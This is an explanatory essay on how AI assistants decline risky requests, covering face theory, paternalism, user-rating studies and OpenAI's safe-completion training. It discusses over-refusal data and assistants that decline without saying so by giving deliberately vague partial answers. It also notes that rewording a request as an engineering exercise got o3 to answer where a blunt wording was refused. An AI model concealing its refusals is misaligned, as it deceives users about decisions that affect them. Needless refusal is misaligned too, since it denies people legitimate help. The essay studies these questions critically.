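# Gentle Redirection and Explicit Refusal: How AI Assistants Decline Risky Requests

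## The ways an assistant can decline

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in ordinary language using large language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous body of it. The companies that build assistants train these models further to help people without doing harm, and this training has to cover the requests an assistant should decline. Some of these are dangerous, such as asking for help with a poisoning. Many are harmless, and *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) includes among them questions too incomplete to answer, tasks outside a model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person.

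An assistant can decline a request by saying so or by steering the conversation somewhere safer. Whether it declines explicitly is separate from how blunt or kind it is.

Suppose that an adult asks for a day-by-day plan for a seven-day water fast, a week of drinking water and eating nothing. If the week goes badly, the person who comes to harm is the person who asked. There is no third party to protect, as there would be with a poisoning. The asker may have read about fasting for months, or may have an eating disorder, and from one message the assistant cannot tell. Suppose also that the company behind the assistant has decided that it should not write the plan. One can quarrel with that decision, but it still leaves open what the assistant should write instead. It might send any of these:

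- Direct refusal: "I can't help with that."
- Explained refusal: "I won't write a plan for this. A week without food can do serious harm, and I have no way of knowing how risky it would be for you."
- Announced redirection: "I won't write a fasting plan, because the risk depends on your health and I can't check it. If you want to lose weight, here is a week of lighter meals. If you are set on fasting, ask a doctor first whether any condition or medicine you have rules it out."
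- Unannounced redirection: "Great that you're thinking about your health! Here's your seven-day plan. Monday: oatmeal and fruit, then lentil soup, then baked fish with vegetables."
- Unannounced partial answer: "Water fasting means taking in nothing but water for a period of time. People do it for religious reasons, to lose weight or out of curiosity, and its effects vary a good deal from person to person."

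In a direct refusal, the assistant says no without giving a reason or an alternative. An explained refusal adds the reason. In an announced redirection, the assistant says no and then offers a safer alternative. In an unannounced redirection, it moves to safer content without mentioning that it is not meeting the original request. In an unannounced partial answer, it gives general information on the topic but leaves out the risky detail without saying so.

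Researchers use overlapping terms for these replies, which causes some confusion. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment on how people react to refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "redirection" only for replies that include an explicit refusal, so it is the announced kind. Their scheme has no category for the lentil soup example. Their "partial compliance" is the unannounced partial answer, a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, which they say creates an "illusion of compliance". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models phrase their refusals, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "partial compliance" for a reply that delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for. They code a reply only on whether it performs the requested task, so they would probably count the general paragraph on fasting as non-compliance, since it contains no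 part of a plan.

### Two questions

The five replies differ in whether the assistant says it is declining and whether it also gives the person something useful.

| | Little or no useful help | Useful help |
|---|---|---|
| States the no | Direct refusal; explained refusal | Announced redirection |
| Does not state the no | A vague reply or a change of subject | Unannounced redirection; unannounced partial answer |

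Neither line in the grid is sharp. The reason in an explained refusal can help a person who did not know the risk, while a week of lighter meals does not help someone who is fasting for religious reasons. Li and colleagues also separate replies that only propose another topic or offer other help from replies that supply the safer material. In the sample wording for redirection in Zheng and colleagues, the assistant says that it can suggest some general resources, which is closer to an offer.

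Li and colleagues call a refusal explicit when the model directly negates the requested act ("I won't write that") and implicit when the user has to infer the refusal. They count "I don't feel comfortable" and "My guidelines won't allow me to do it" as implicit, though a user who asked for a fasting plan would not expect one after reading either sentence. Their implicit category is therefore much wider than unannounced steering, in which the user can read the whole reply without learning that the assistant has been set not to do what they asked.

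A user may not realize that an assistant has declined a request, even when the reply seems off. Someone who asks about fasting and gets a recipe for lentil soup will notice the mismatch but can't tell whether the assistant misread the question, lacked the information or was steering them away from the topic. A partial answer can hide both the gap and the reason for it, because someone new to a subject may not notice that anything is missing.

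Whether a refusal is gentle is separate from whether it is open. The announced redirection above is gentle and open, while "I can't help with that" is open but fairly cold. The unannounced redirection is gentle but concealed. A reply can also be neither gentle nor open, such as a lecture on vanity and crash diets that never mentions that the assistant won't provide a plan.

A refusal that gives a reason can still be harsh. Li and colleagues sort the reasons models give by where they place responsibility. "I don't know enough about your health" attributes the refusal to the assistant's limits, "my guidelines don't allow it" attributes it to the company's decision, and "Starving yourself is irresponsible" blames the person asking. The last reply would count as an honest explained refusal, but it is harsher than a direct refusal with no reason.

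### Why a no is costly

Sociologists and linguists studied the awkwardness of refusing long before chatbots existed. Their central idea is face, which Erving Goffman, the sociologist who gave the term its academic use, defined as the positive social value a person claims through the stance others take them to have adopted in an encounter. In "On Face-Work", an essay in *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) writes that when events contradict that claim, the person is likely to feel ashamed and inferior, and may lose composure altogether.

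Asking for help puts face at risk, because the asker assumes a relationship that the other person can then deny. People try to spare each other this loss of face. Goffman gives the example of etiquette that warned men not to ask for New Year's Eve dates too early in the season, because a woman asked that early would struggle to find a gentle excuse.

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) extended the idea to explain why speakers of different languages build polite sentences in very similar ways. They distinguished positive face, the wish to have others value one's self-image, from negative face, the wish to act without imposition. Li and colleagues, who apply the theory to language models, point out that a refusal threatens both because it rejects what the asker expected and gets in the way of what they were trying to do. In the water-fast case, "I can't help with that" blocks the plan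 and also suggests that a sensible person would not have wanted one.

People soften refusals in fairly predictable ways. CARLA, a language-teaching research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of a boss who asks an employee to stay until nine in the evening. The employee replies that they would really like to, but they can't, they're sorry, they have plans, and they really can't stay. Two of those five parts are the refusal, and the other three soften it. According to CARLA, Americans who turn down someone of equal status generally express regret or apologize and then give an excuse. A guide to Spanish refusals from Indiana University includes the same apologies and reasons, and adds offering an alternative, such as dinner next week instead of the party.

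In most of these, the speaker softens the refusal by adding to it, and the refusal stays clear. But the Spanish list also includes the indefinite reply ("I don't know if I'll have time"), which leaves it unclear whether the speaker is refusing. Human politeness therefore has precedents for both kinds of redirection, so we can't settle the choice between them by saying that polite people use the unannounced kind.

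The softeners also have drawbacks. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the literature, a speaker who apologizes gives up some of their own face, while suggestions and offers impose on the hearer's negative face. The second drawback matters for redirection. The adult who asked about fasting did not ask for a meal plan, and an assistant that produces one has decided what they ought to want. This is also true when the assistant announces the redirection, so an announced redirection is more intrusive than a flat no in this respect, though kinder in another.

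Brown and Levinson's theory also distinguishes between speaking on record and off record. A speaker who goes on record makes the intention clear, with or without softening. University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a teaching handout on the theory, describes going off record as ambiguous enough that nobody can hold the speaker to one intent. The university's companion exercise, *Social interaction and face*, gives the example of a person at a bus stop with no money. "Give me some money!" is bald and on record. Apologizing for the trouble and asking for a loan until tomorrow is on record and softened. Remarking aloud that one forgot to go to the bank is off record.

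The direct refusal matches the bald demand, and the explained refusal and announced redirection match the softened request. Unannounced steering looks like the remark about the bank, but that remark works only if somebody at the bus stop catches it. Goffman describes hinting as resting on a tacit agreement, in which the sender acts as though nothing official has passed and the recipient, who has understood, plays along. A user who takes the lentil soup for a clumsy answer has missed the hint, so there is no such agreement. This case is closer to another practice Goffman noted, in which people sometimes word their replies with careful ambiguity to preserve the other person's face, even when this does nothing for that person's welfare.

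It is uncertain how far any of this applies to software. Goffman wrote about people who witness and judge one another, and a person may care much less about a program's judgment. Li and colleagues apply face theory to sixteen models' replies but concede that they did not test how users react. Linguists also disagree about the theory. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that Brown and Levinson described the softening of face threats in general, and that analysts should not predict from a theory what people will find polite. Pinker, in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, objects that Brown and Levinson's theory assumes speakers always cooperate, when their goals may conflict. Goals clearly conflict when an assistant declines a request. Both objections are reasons to ask users directly, and when Zheng and colleagues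 did so, people preferred the unannounced partial answer to the other ways of declining.

### Steering people for their own good

Refusing to help with the fast raises the question of paternalism, because the risk falls on the person asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes the other person will be better off. Declining to write a fasting plan may not meet the first condition, since the adult remains free to fast and to find a plan elsewhere. It may not meet the third either, since a company that worries about its users may also worry about lawsuits. But the entry lists lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, as clear cases of interference. Few people would claim a right to a fasting plan from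 a chatbot, but a right to know that the chatbot is declining is much easier to defend.

Soft paternalism is the milder idea of steering people towards what one thinks is good for them while leaving other options open. The encyclopedia discusses it as libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's name for their proposals for "nudges". Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level but still sells the rest.

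Philosophers often use "soft paternalism" for a stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Joel Feinberg. On this view, one may step in when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, to inform them or point out a mistake in their reasoning, but must respect the choice they then make. John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him, one may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. In the case of the water fast, this view would support telling the adult about the danger and asking what they already know. It would not justify steering someone who had heard the warning and still wanted to go ahead, but it would not oblige anyone to help them either.

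Nudges differ in how easily people can recognize them. The encyclopedia contrasts cigarette warnings, whose purpose is plain, with a cafeteria where students see the food but do not know why it is arranged as it is. The hardest to recognize was in an experiment where a painting of eyes above an office coffee pot made workers pay for their coffee more often. Most of the workers questioned had not noticed the painting or had not connected it with payment.

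An announced redirection is close to a cigarette warning, because the person can see the attempt to influence them. An unannounced one is more like a cafeteria that puts cake on a lower shelf, except that the cafeteria still sells the cake, while the assistant's reply leaves out what the person asked for. The person can find other options only outside the conversation, and they have less reason to look for them if they don't know the assistant has declined.

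A nudge can still work when people are told about it. The encyclopedia cites work by Loewenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care, in which a default choice kept its effect after people learned that someone had picked it because defaults usually influence choices. This is one finding about one kind of medical choice, and it may not apply to a frustrated user of an AI assistant.

The case for redirection is that an explicit refusal can shame someone who meant no harm and leave them without help, perhaps driving them to a worse source. Redirection avoids the rebuff and gives them something useful, such as a meal plan or a question to ask a doctor. OpenAI's safe-completion training method is based on a similar idea, that the model should give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows.

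The case against unannounced steering is that it hides a decision from the person it affects. An adult who is told that the assistant won't help with a fast can object, explain that a doctor is already supervising it, or go elsewhere. They can't do any of this with confidence if the assistant simply suggests soup instead, and it has treated them as someone who can't cope with a refusal.

Like an unannounced redirection, an announced one still offers the person help, and it avoids the objection that the assistant is hiding its decision. Defenders of unannounced redirection therefore have to show that saying no does harm in itself, even when help follows immediately. Perhaps the refusal still stings, or prompts the user to reword the request until the assistant gives in.

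## Which refusals users prefer

Asking people to rate different refusals is one way to find out whether an explicit refusal does harm in itself. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two such studies, one on requests a model can't meet for technical reasons and one on requests that policy forbids. The studies compared a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and a "diverting" one, which was the closest of the four to redirection. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

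That counts in favour of redirection over a bare refusal. But Wester and colleagues compared denials only with other denials, so they could not learn how people respond to a reply that declines without saying so. A year later, Zheng and colleagues tested such a reply, which they called partial compliance. They compared it with a full answer and with direct refusal, explained refusal and redirection, which they adapted from the earlier work. Their participants' preference for partial compliance is the main experimental support for declining without an explicit refusal, so the details of the design matter.

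### How the experiment worked

The team first needed questions that people might ask for good or bad reasons, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" In the harmless version, the participant played a nutritionist writing material for clients. In the malicious version, they were making a misleading advertisement for a fad diet and wanted facts to cherry-pick. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the questions and motives, then checked that each motive matched its label as harmless or malicious. Six people also judged each pairing of question and motive, and the team kept only those where at least five agreed with the label. That left 45 questions, and the experiment used 20 of them, five each on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

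GPT-4o also wrote five replies to every question. Four declined in some way and the fifth answered in full.

The 480 participants all lived in the United States and were recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each used four mock chatbots, one per area. For each chatbot, they picked two topics from a list of five. On each topic, they read a question with an assigned motive, then rated the reply as soon as they saw it. One motive was harmless and the other malicious, in random order.

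For one group of participants, the chatbots answered every harmless question in full and declined every malicious one. For the other group they did the reverse, so they declined the nutritionist's question and answered the advertiser's in full. Every participant therefore saw four full answers and one example of each way of declining. The team rotated the pairings so that each way of declining appeared equally often in each area. The 480 participants gave eight ratings each, for a total of 3,840. Half of these were for full answers, and about 480 were for each way of declining.

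Participants used seven-point scales to rate how helpful, transparent and ethically appropriate the reply was, how satisfied, frustrated and disturbed they felt, and how likely they were to keep using the chatbot.

### The scores

The appendix reports the results as regression coefficients. Each one shows how many points higher or lower a kind of reply scored than a full answer. On the frustration scale, a higher score is worse.

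| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (baseline score) | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Unannounced partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Announced redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

The partial answer had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on all four scales. For helpfulness, the coefficients imply a rating of about 1.7 out of 7 for a direct refusal and about 4, the midpoint, for a partial answer. The partial answer was the best-rated way of declining, but it still left people a good deal less happy than an answer did.

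Zheng and colleagues conclude that explained refusal did slightly better than redirection, particularly on transparency. It led by two-thirds of a point on that measure, which accounts for most of its overall lead. The two were nearly level on satisfaction and frustration, and redirection led by about 0.3 on helpfulness. This pattern makes sense, since a reason shows people how the assistant reached its decision and an alternative gives them something to do next. A reply could easily contain both, like the announced redirection in the water-fast example, but the experiment didn't include one.

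The more serious gap in the design is that redirection and the partial answer differ both in whether they announce the refusal and in how much they give. Redirection says no and then offers something related, while the partial answer goes straight to general information. Participants who preferred the partial answer may have been glad not to hear a no, or may simply have been glad to get some information. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to show people the same general information twice, once with an opening sentence such as "I'll explain the basics, but I'm leaving out the details" and once without it. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the partial answer's advantage comes from concealing the refusal.

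The choice of questions may also have made the partial answer look better. All of them were meant to look neutral, and some were as innocent as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are some theories about alien life?" Almost anyone would find a refusal to explain vaccines absurd. The questions were also broad, so a general answer comes fairly close to meeting them. But if someone asks for a day-by-day fasting plan, a paragraph of general information gives them none of what they asked for. The gap between a partial answer and an honest refusal might well be smaller for narrow requests like this.

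Zheng and colleagues found that the participant's motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. They also report that participants rated refusals, especially partial answers, lower when the motive was malicious, but this finding is doubtful. Anyone whose malicious request was refused belonged to the group whose harmless requests got full answers, so for any one kind of reply, the motive and the group always changed together. Their statistical model includes both, but the data can't separate their effects, so no single coefficient means much by itself.

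Adding the published coefficients together gives a more reliable picture. Compared with a full answer to a harmless question, a partial answer lowered satisfaction by about 1.6 points regardless of the participant's motive. A direct refusal lowered it by about 3.9 points with a harmless motive and 3.3 with a malicious one. Participants playing a wrongdoer apparently minded a direct refusal slightly less, as one would expect. This fits the study's broader conclusion that the form of the reply matters more to users than the reason behind the request.

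### Whether participants noticed the omission

A partial answer works by not drawing attention to what it leaves out, so it matters whether the people rating it noticed the omission. None of the survey questions in the appendix asks whether the chatbot withheld anything. The closest one asks how far the chatbot complied with the request. On that question, the partial answer scored 1.34 points below a full answer, redirection 3.13 below and a direct refusal 4.18 below. Participants did notice that they were getting less, but their ratings don't show whether they thought the chatbot had chosen to withhold information, didn't have it, or had written a poor reply.

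Participants also rated how far each reply seemed "transparent in its decision-making about what to disclose". An explained refusal states the decision and the reason for it. For the partial answer, GPT-4o was instructed to write a vague or incomplete reply that never mentioned its own limitations. Yet the partial answer was rated slightly more transparent, at 0.94 points below a full answer, compared with 1.10 points below for the explained refusal. If participants had known that the partial answer was withholding information without saying so, they would probably have rated the explained refusal as much more transparent.

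The most likely explanation is that people can rate only the openness they perceive. A concealed omission doesn't lower a reply's transparency score if users don't notice it, whereas a reply that admits to withholding something draws attention to the omission. The score therefore can't be used to determine whether users mind being steered without being told. It may also partly reflect general approval, because the scores for transparency, satisfaction and helpfulness tended to rise and fall together.

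Similar doubts apply to the ethical ratings. Participants judged how appropriate each reply was "from an ethical standpoint". The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in their scores, and the motive less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues infer that what models do shapes what people believe models should do. A simpler explanation is that people rate a reply as more ethical when it gives them what they wanted. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that participants considered the concealment and approved of it.

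Participants were debriefed only after they had rated every reply. Whatever the debriefing told them, the results therefore include no ratings from people who had just learned that a reply was deliberately incomplete. Such ratings would be the relevant ones for judging the argument against unannounced steering, which depends on how people feel about a decision once they know that someone has made it for them.

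Zheng and colleagues list several limits of their study. Participants saw single, prewritten replies and could not respond to them. They all lived in one country, and the team did not balance the sample by age or background. The team also could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

The role-playing also matters because someone pretending to be a nutritionist won't act on the answer and so will never find out that it lacked something, whereas an adult who has decided to fast for a week might discover the gap on the fourth day.

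The ratings show that people strongly dislike a bare refusal and that general information softens the disappointment a good deal. In their discussion, Zheng and colleagues go beyond this evidence by describing partial compliance as a design philosophy that "acknowledges user autonomy while maintaining safety boundaries". The survey didn't measure autonomy, and people can't easily exercise it if they don't know that the assistant has declined.

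### How models decline, and what their training rewards

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether models decline in the way participants preferred. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, 45 neutral questions of their own and 440 from CASE-Bench, a test set of requests that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. Each model received every question three times: alone, with a harmless motive and with a malicious one. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into the five types.

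Partial answers were the nine models' least common way of declining. OpenAI's GPT-4 models relied most on direct refusals, while Claude leaned towards redirection. The models often answered a neutral question in full when the user's motive was harmless and declined it in some way when the motive was malicious.

The sorting method may have missed some partial answers, because they are meant to look like ordinary answers and GPT-4o had to spot the deliberate gaps from the text. The models are also old now, so the more recent audit by Li and colleagues is a better guide to how models word their refusals in 2026.

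The third part of the study looked at reward models, the systems that score answers during training. If a reward model gives vague answers low scores, training will steer an assistant away from them even if users prefer them. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores that five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, gave to the five kinds of reply.

"Gentle Redirection and Explicit Refusal" reports that the scorers often favoured partial answers least among the ways of declining, which conflicts with what users preferred. The detailed rankings are more mixed. For neutral questions with no stated motive, four of the six scorers ranked the partial answer second, three of them directly behind the full answer, much as participants had. When the motive was malicious, four of the six ranked it last, and several ranked the direct refusal first. For the harmful-looking requests in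 CASE-Bench, three of the six ranked the partial answer last under every condition, and two others did so under at least one.

The conflict between scorers and users arises mainly when a request looks dangerous or the person asking has said they mean harm. Zheng and colleagues regard this conflict as a fault in the training signal, but whether it is one depends on what the signal is for. A reward model has to take into account the people a reply might harm, while the participants rated only how well the reply served them. A scorer is not obviously wrong to rate a plain refusal above a vague half-answer when the user is planning a fraud.

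### Votes on real requests

An experiment with assigned roles can't show what people do when they want the answer themselves. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons with a single prompt and one reply from each model. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the replies he had held back for testing.

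The labels separate two reasons for declining. An ethical refusal declines a request on grounds of safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites the model's limits, such as having no access to live prices. Pasch also labelled disclaimers, in which the model voices a reservation and then attempts the task. In one example, a model says it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas the user wanted.

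Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. After controlling for the competing models and reply length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the software, while an ethical refusal can come across as a judgment of the person asking. This fits the theory of face. But Chatbot Arena records only which response users choose, not why, so the votes can't confirm Pasch's explanation. The two kinds of refusal also come in response to different prompts. Someone asking for today's gold price, for example, may know that the model can't look it up.

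Ethical refusals that were closer in meaning to the prompt won slightly more often, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity (a standard deviation is a measure of how much a quantity typically varies). Longer refusals did much better, gaining 9 points per standard deviation of length. Pasch concludes that assistants should avoid formulaic refusals and give context, reasons or alternatives. This advice may be sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because longer replies of every kind did better in the same data, by about 8 points per standard deviation. Most of the advantage of longer refusals could therefore come from a general preference for longer replies, regardless of what the extra words say.

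Voters were also a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly out of bounds. Pasch ran the prompts that had met an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. But 70% of the refusals were of prompts the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Much of the dislike of refusals in this data is therefore probably dislike of over-refusal, which better wording would do little to reduce.

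Pasch also breaks the results down by type of content and finds the highest win rates for refusals of hateful and illegal requests. This breakdown deserves little weight, partly because only 41 prompts fell into the hate category. The figures for sexual content also match those for violent content in every column, and the figures for the two categories of illegal activity match each other. That would be an odd coincidence for groups of such different sizes.

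Voters penalized ethical disclaimers, which state a reservation and then do the task, much less than ethical refusals. Disclaimers won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary replies, while refusals won 4%. After the same statistical adjustments, the penalty was about 7 percentage points for a disclaimer and about 37 for a refusal. This suggests that most of the penalty for refusing comes from leaving the person without help, and only a small part from stating a reservation. The comparison isn't exact, since an announced redirection does something other than the requested task. Still, the result weakens the argument that an assistant must hide its refusal to stay useful.

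These votes can't directly test how users respond to unannounced partial answers. Such an answer contains no refusal or disclaimer, so the classifier would probably have labeled it an ordinary reply. Pasch counted a reply as a refusal if the model did not address the task, even when it gave reasons or suggested alternatives, so direct refusals, explained refusals and announced redirections all fall into one group.

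Unlike people using a single assistant, Chatbot Arena voters see two replies side by side, so when one model leaves something out, the other may supply it. Refusals may therefore look worse on the site than elsewhere, and a vague answer that goes unnoticed in ordinary use might lose badly there. Voters have also chosen to spend their time comparing models, and Pasch warns that they may not represent users in general.

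### Repeated refusals and confident mistakes

People's patience with an assistant may change as they meet more refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 replies from one AI system, which refused never, occasionally or often, and in some versions gave a reason. The system refused for lack of knowledge, not for safety, and the reasons it gave were that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted. The team took the questions from TruthfulQA, which covers general subjects such as health, law and finance, and left out polarizing ones.

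Giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but made no difference when they were frequent. Zheng and colleagues could not have found this, because each of their participants saw only one explained refusal. If the pattern carries over to safety refusals, an assistant that declines too often can't make up for it by explaining its refusals well, and adding reasons will help most in products that rarely refuse.

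Some of the replies in the experiment were deliberately false. Participants rated these as less accurate than the true answers, so on average they had some sense that something was wrong. They were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals. This is the clearest reason not to let satisfaction decide how an assistant should decline, since by that measure it should make something up rather than admit that it can't answer. A preference for vague answers over honest refusals could have a similar cause, because both false and vague answers spare people from getting nothing.

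Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would trust a system's answers more if it sometimes declined, since it might seem more careful about what it did say. Participants did not rate its answers as more accurate. People who scored high on need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty, viewed systems that refused less favorably and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. An assistant therefore can't count on explicit refusals to earn trust, at least within 18 replies.

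Even here, participants rated one reply after another and never pressed the system on an answer, as they could in a conversation. Zheng and colleagues leave multi-turn exchanges to future work, and Li and colleagues cite 2026 research on mental-health support in which people experience refusal as part of a continuing relationship. This matters particularly for the partial answer, because its advantage may not last beyond the next message. Someone who asks how to fast for a week and gets a paragraph on why people fast will probably ask again, more precisely. The assistant must then either give another vague answer, which makes the evasion easier to spot, or explicitly refuse.

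## OpenAI's safe-completion training

Zheng and colleagues found that reward models often gave partial answers low scores when a request looked dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with safe-completion training, which rewards such answers as long as they contain nothing dangerous. OpenAI's earlier training taught a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead, so a model can fulfill the harmless parts of a request.

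### The firework question

OpenAI's short account of the change, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, starts with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing a Fourth of July show or a school project, or may want to build explosives. OpenAI calls such a request dual-use because the user's intent is unclear and the information can serve harmless or harmful ends. These requests are especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

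A model that can only comply or refuse handles dual-use requests badly. If it refuses a question, a firework crew gets no help, and if it answers, someone building a bomb can get the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the technical paper on safe-completion training, describes how this forced the people who write safety rules to either block whole subjects, such as virology, or leave a route to dangerous detail.

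The paper shows how OpenAI's o3, a model with the older refusal training, answered two versions of the firework question. When the question was worded like an engineering exercise and asked for the electrical requirements of a remote ignition system and the chance that it would fail, o3 worked out the figures and added a parts list. When the question asked for the same information but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" (a pyrogen is a material used in fireworks), o3 apologized and said it couldn't help.

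Yuan and colleagues label the blunter version malicious, although it expresses no wish to hurt anyone. This makes the example stronger evidence against refusal training than they suggest, because a hobbyist who asked clumsily would have got no help, while someone who knew how to sound like an engineer got a full answer.

GPT-5 answered the engineering version differently. It said that it couldn't give detailed instructions or calculate the failure rate because that could enable harm. It directed the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a calculation template with the numbers left blank. This is a good announced redirection because a licensed crew can get the missing figures from the manufacturer, and the answer teaches very little to someone improvising a bomb.

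The paper includes GPT-5's reply only to the engineering version. The example therefore shows that GPT-5 handled a hard request well, but not that it avoids o3's fault of treating the two wordings differently.

### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI assigns each safety-related request to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. Each category has a specification that separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

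The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. OpenAI produces the examples in four steps:

1. It attaches the relevant specification to a request, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it replies, produces a line of reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which has the specification, acts as judge and filters out examples with unsafe answers.
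4. The model in training learns from the original request, without the specification, paired with the saved reasoning and answer.

Because the final examples leave out the rules, the model has to learn to recall and apply them by itself. This much comes from deliberative alignment. The new part is the instruction in the first step, which used to ask the reasoning model to decide between complying and refusing. It now offers a choice of three responses:

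- Direct answer: the model answers in full, because the request is harmless.
- Safe-completion: the model gives general guidance without working instructions, because the rules restrict the content but don't forbid it outright.
- Refuse with redirection: the model politely declines, with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, because it can't safely meet even part of the request.

OpenAI thus uses "safe-completion" for both the whole method and the restricted answer in this list, which matters for what the method requires a model to disclose.

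OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour to suit the new approach. Under the old rules, a model refused anything that too closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rules restrict answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving a procedure, solving a practical problem or disclosing sensitive data. A model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies, but only with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

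The model should still refuse when a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for is general enough to be allowed otherwise. OpenAI's description of the method as centred on the answer is therefore accurate for ambiguous requests but not for openly malicious ones.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the ones that earn high rewards. Two reward models each take the request and the final answer as input and output a score between 0 and 1.

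The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the specification and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline and minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, *h*, covers two ways of being useful. An answer can help directly by doing what the user asked. It can also help indirectly, by supporting the user's wider goals and well-being with relevant alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". A high rating on either is enough for a high score. The reward is the product of the two scores:

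*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose the company's rules forbid writing the seven-day water fast plan that the adult wants. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Reply | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full seven-day plan | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A shortened plan that still contains some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
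| A stated no, a week of lighter meals and advice to see a doctor | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General information on fasting, with no mention of what is missing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, a seriously unsafe answer earns little or no reward, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, the full plan would earn 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. Multiplication also gives the flat refusal a low reward, because it is perfectly safe but almost useless. Training that rewarded correct refusals would have given it a high one.

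The shortened plan scores slightly higher than both safe replies. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets a little extra helpfulness make up for a small violation. How often that happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls for minor violations, and the paper gives no figures for this.

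### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Its two models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completion. The other pair was two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. Those two differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

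The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from anonymized ChatGPT traffic, and each model answered each request four times. About two-thirds of the requests concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model classified each request as benign, dual-use or malicious based on its wording. Automated graders marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness averages include only the safe answers.

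| Request | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 percentage points | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Up 10 percentage points | Much higher |

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use requests, as the theory predicted, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

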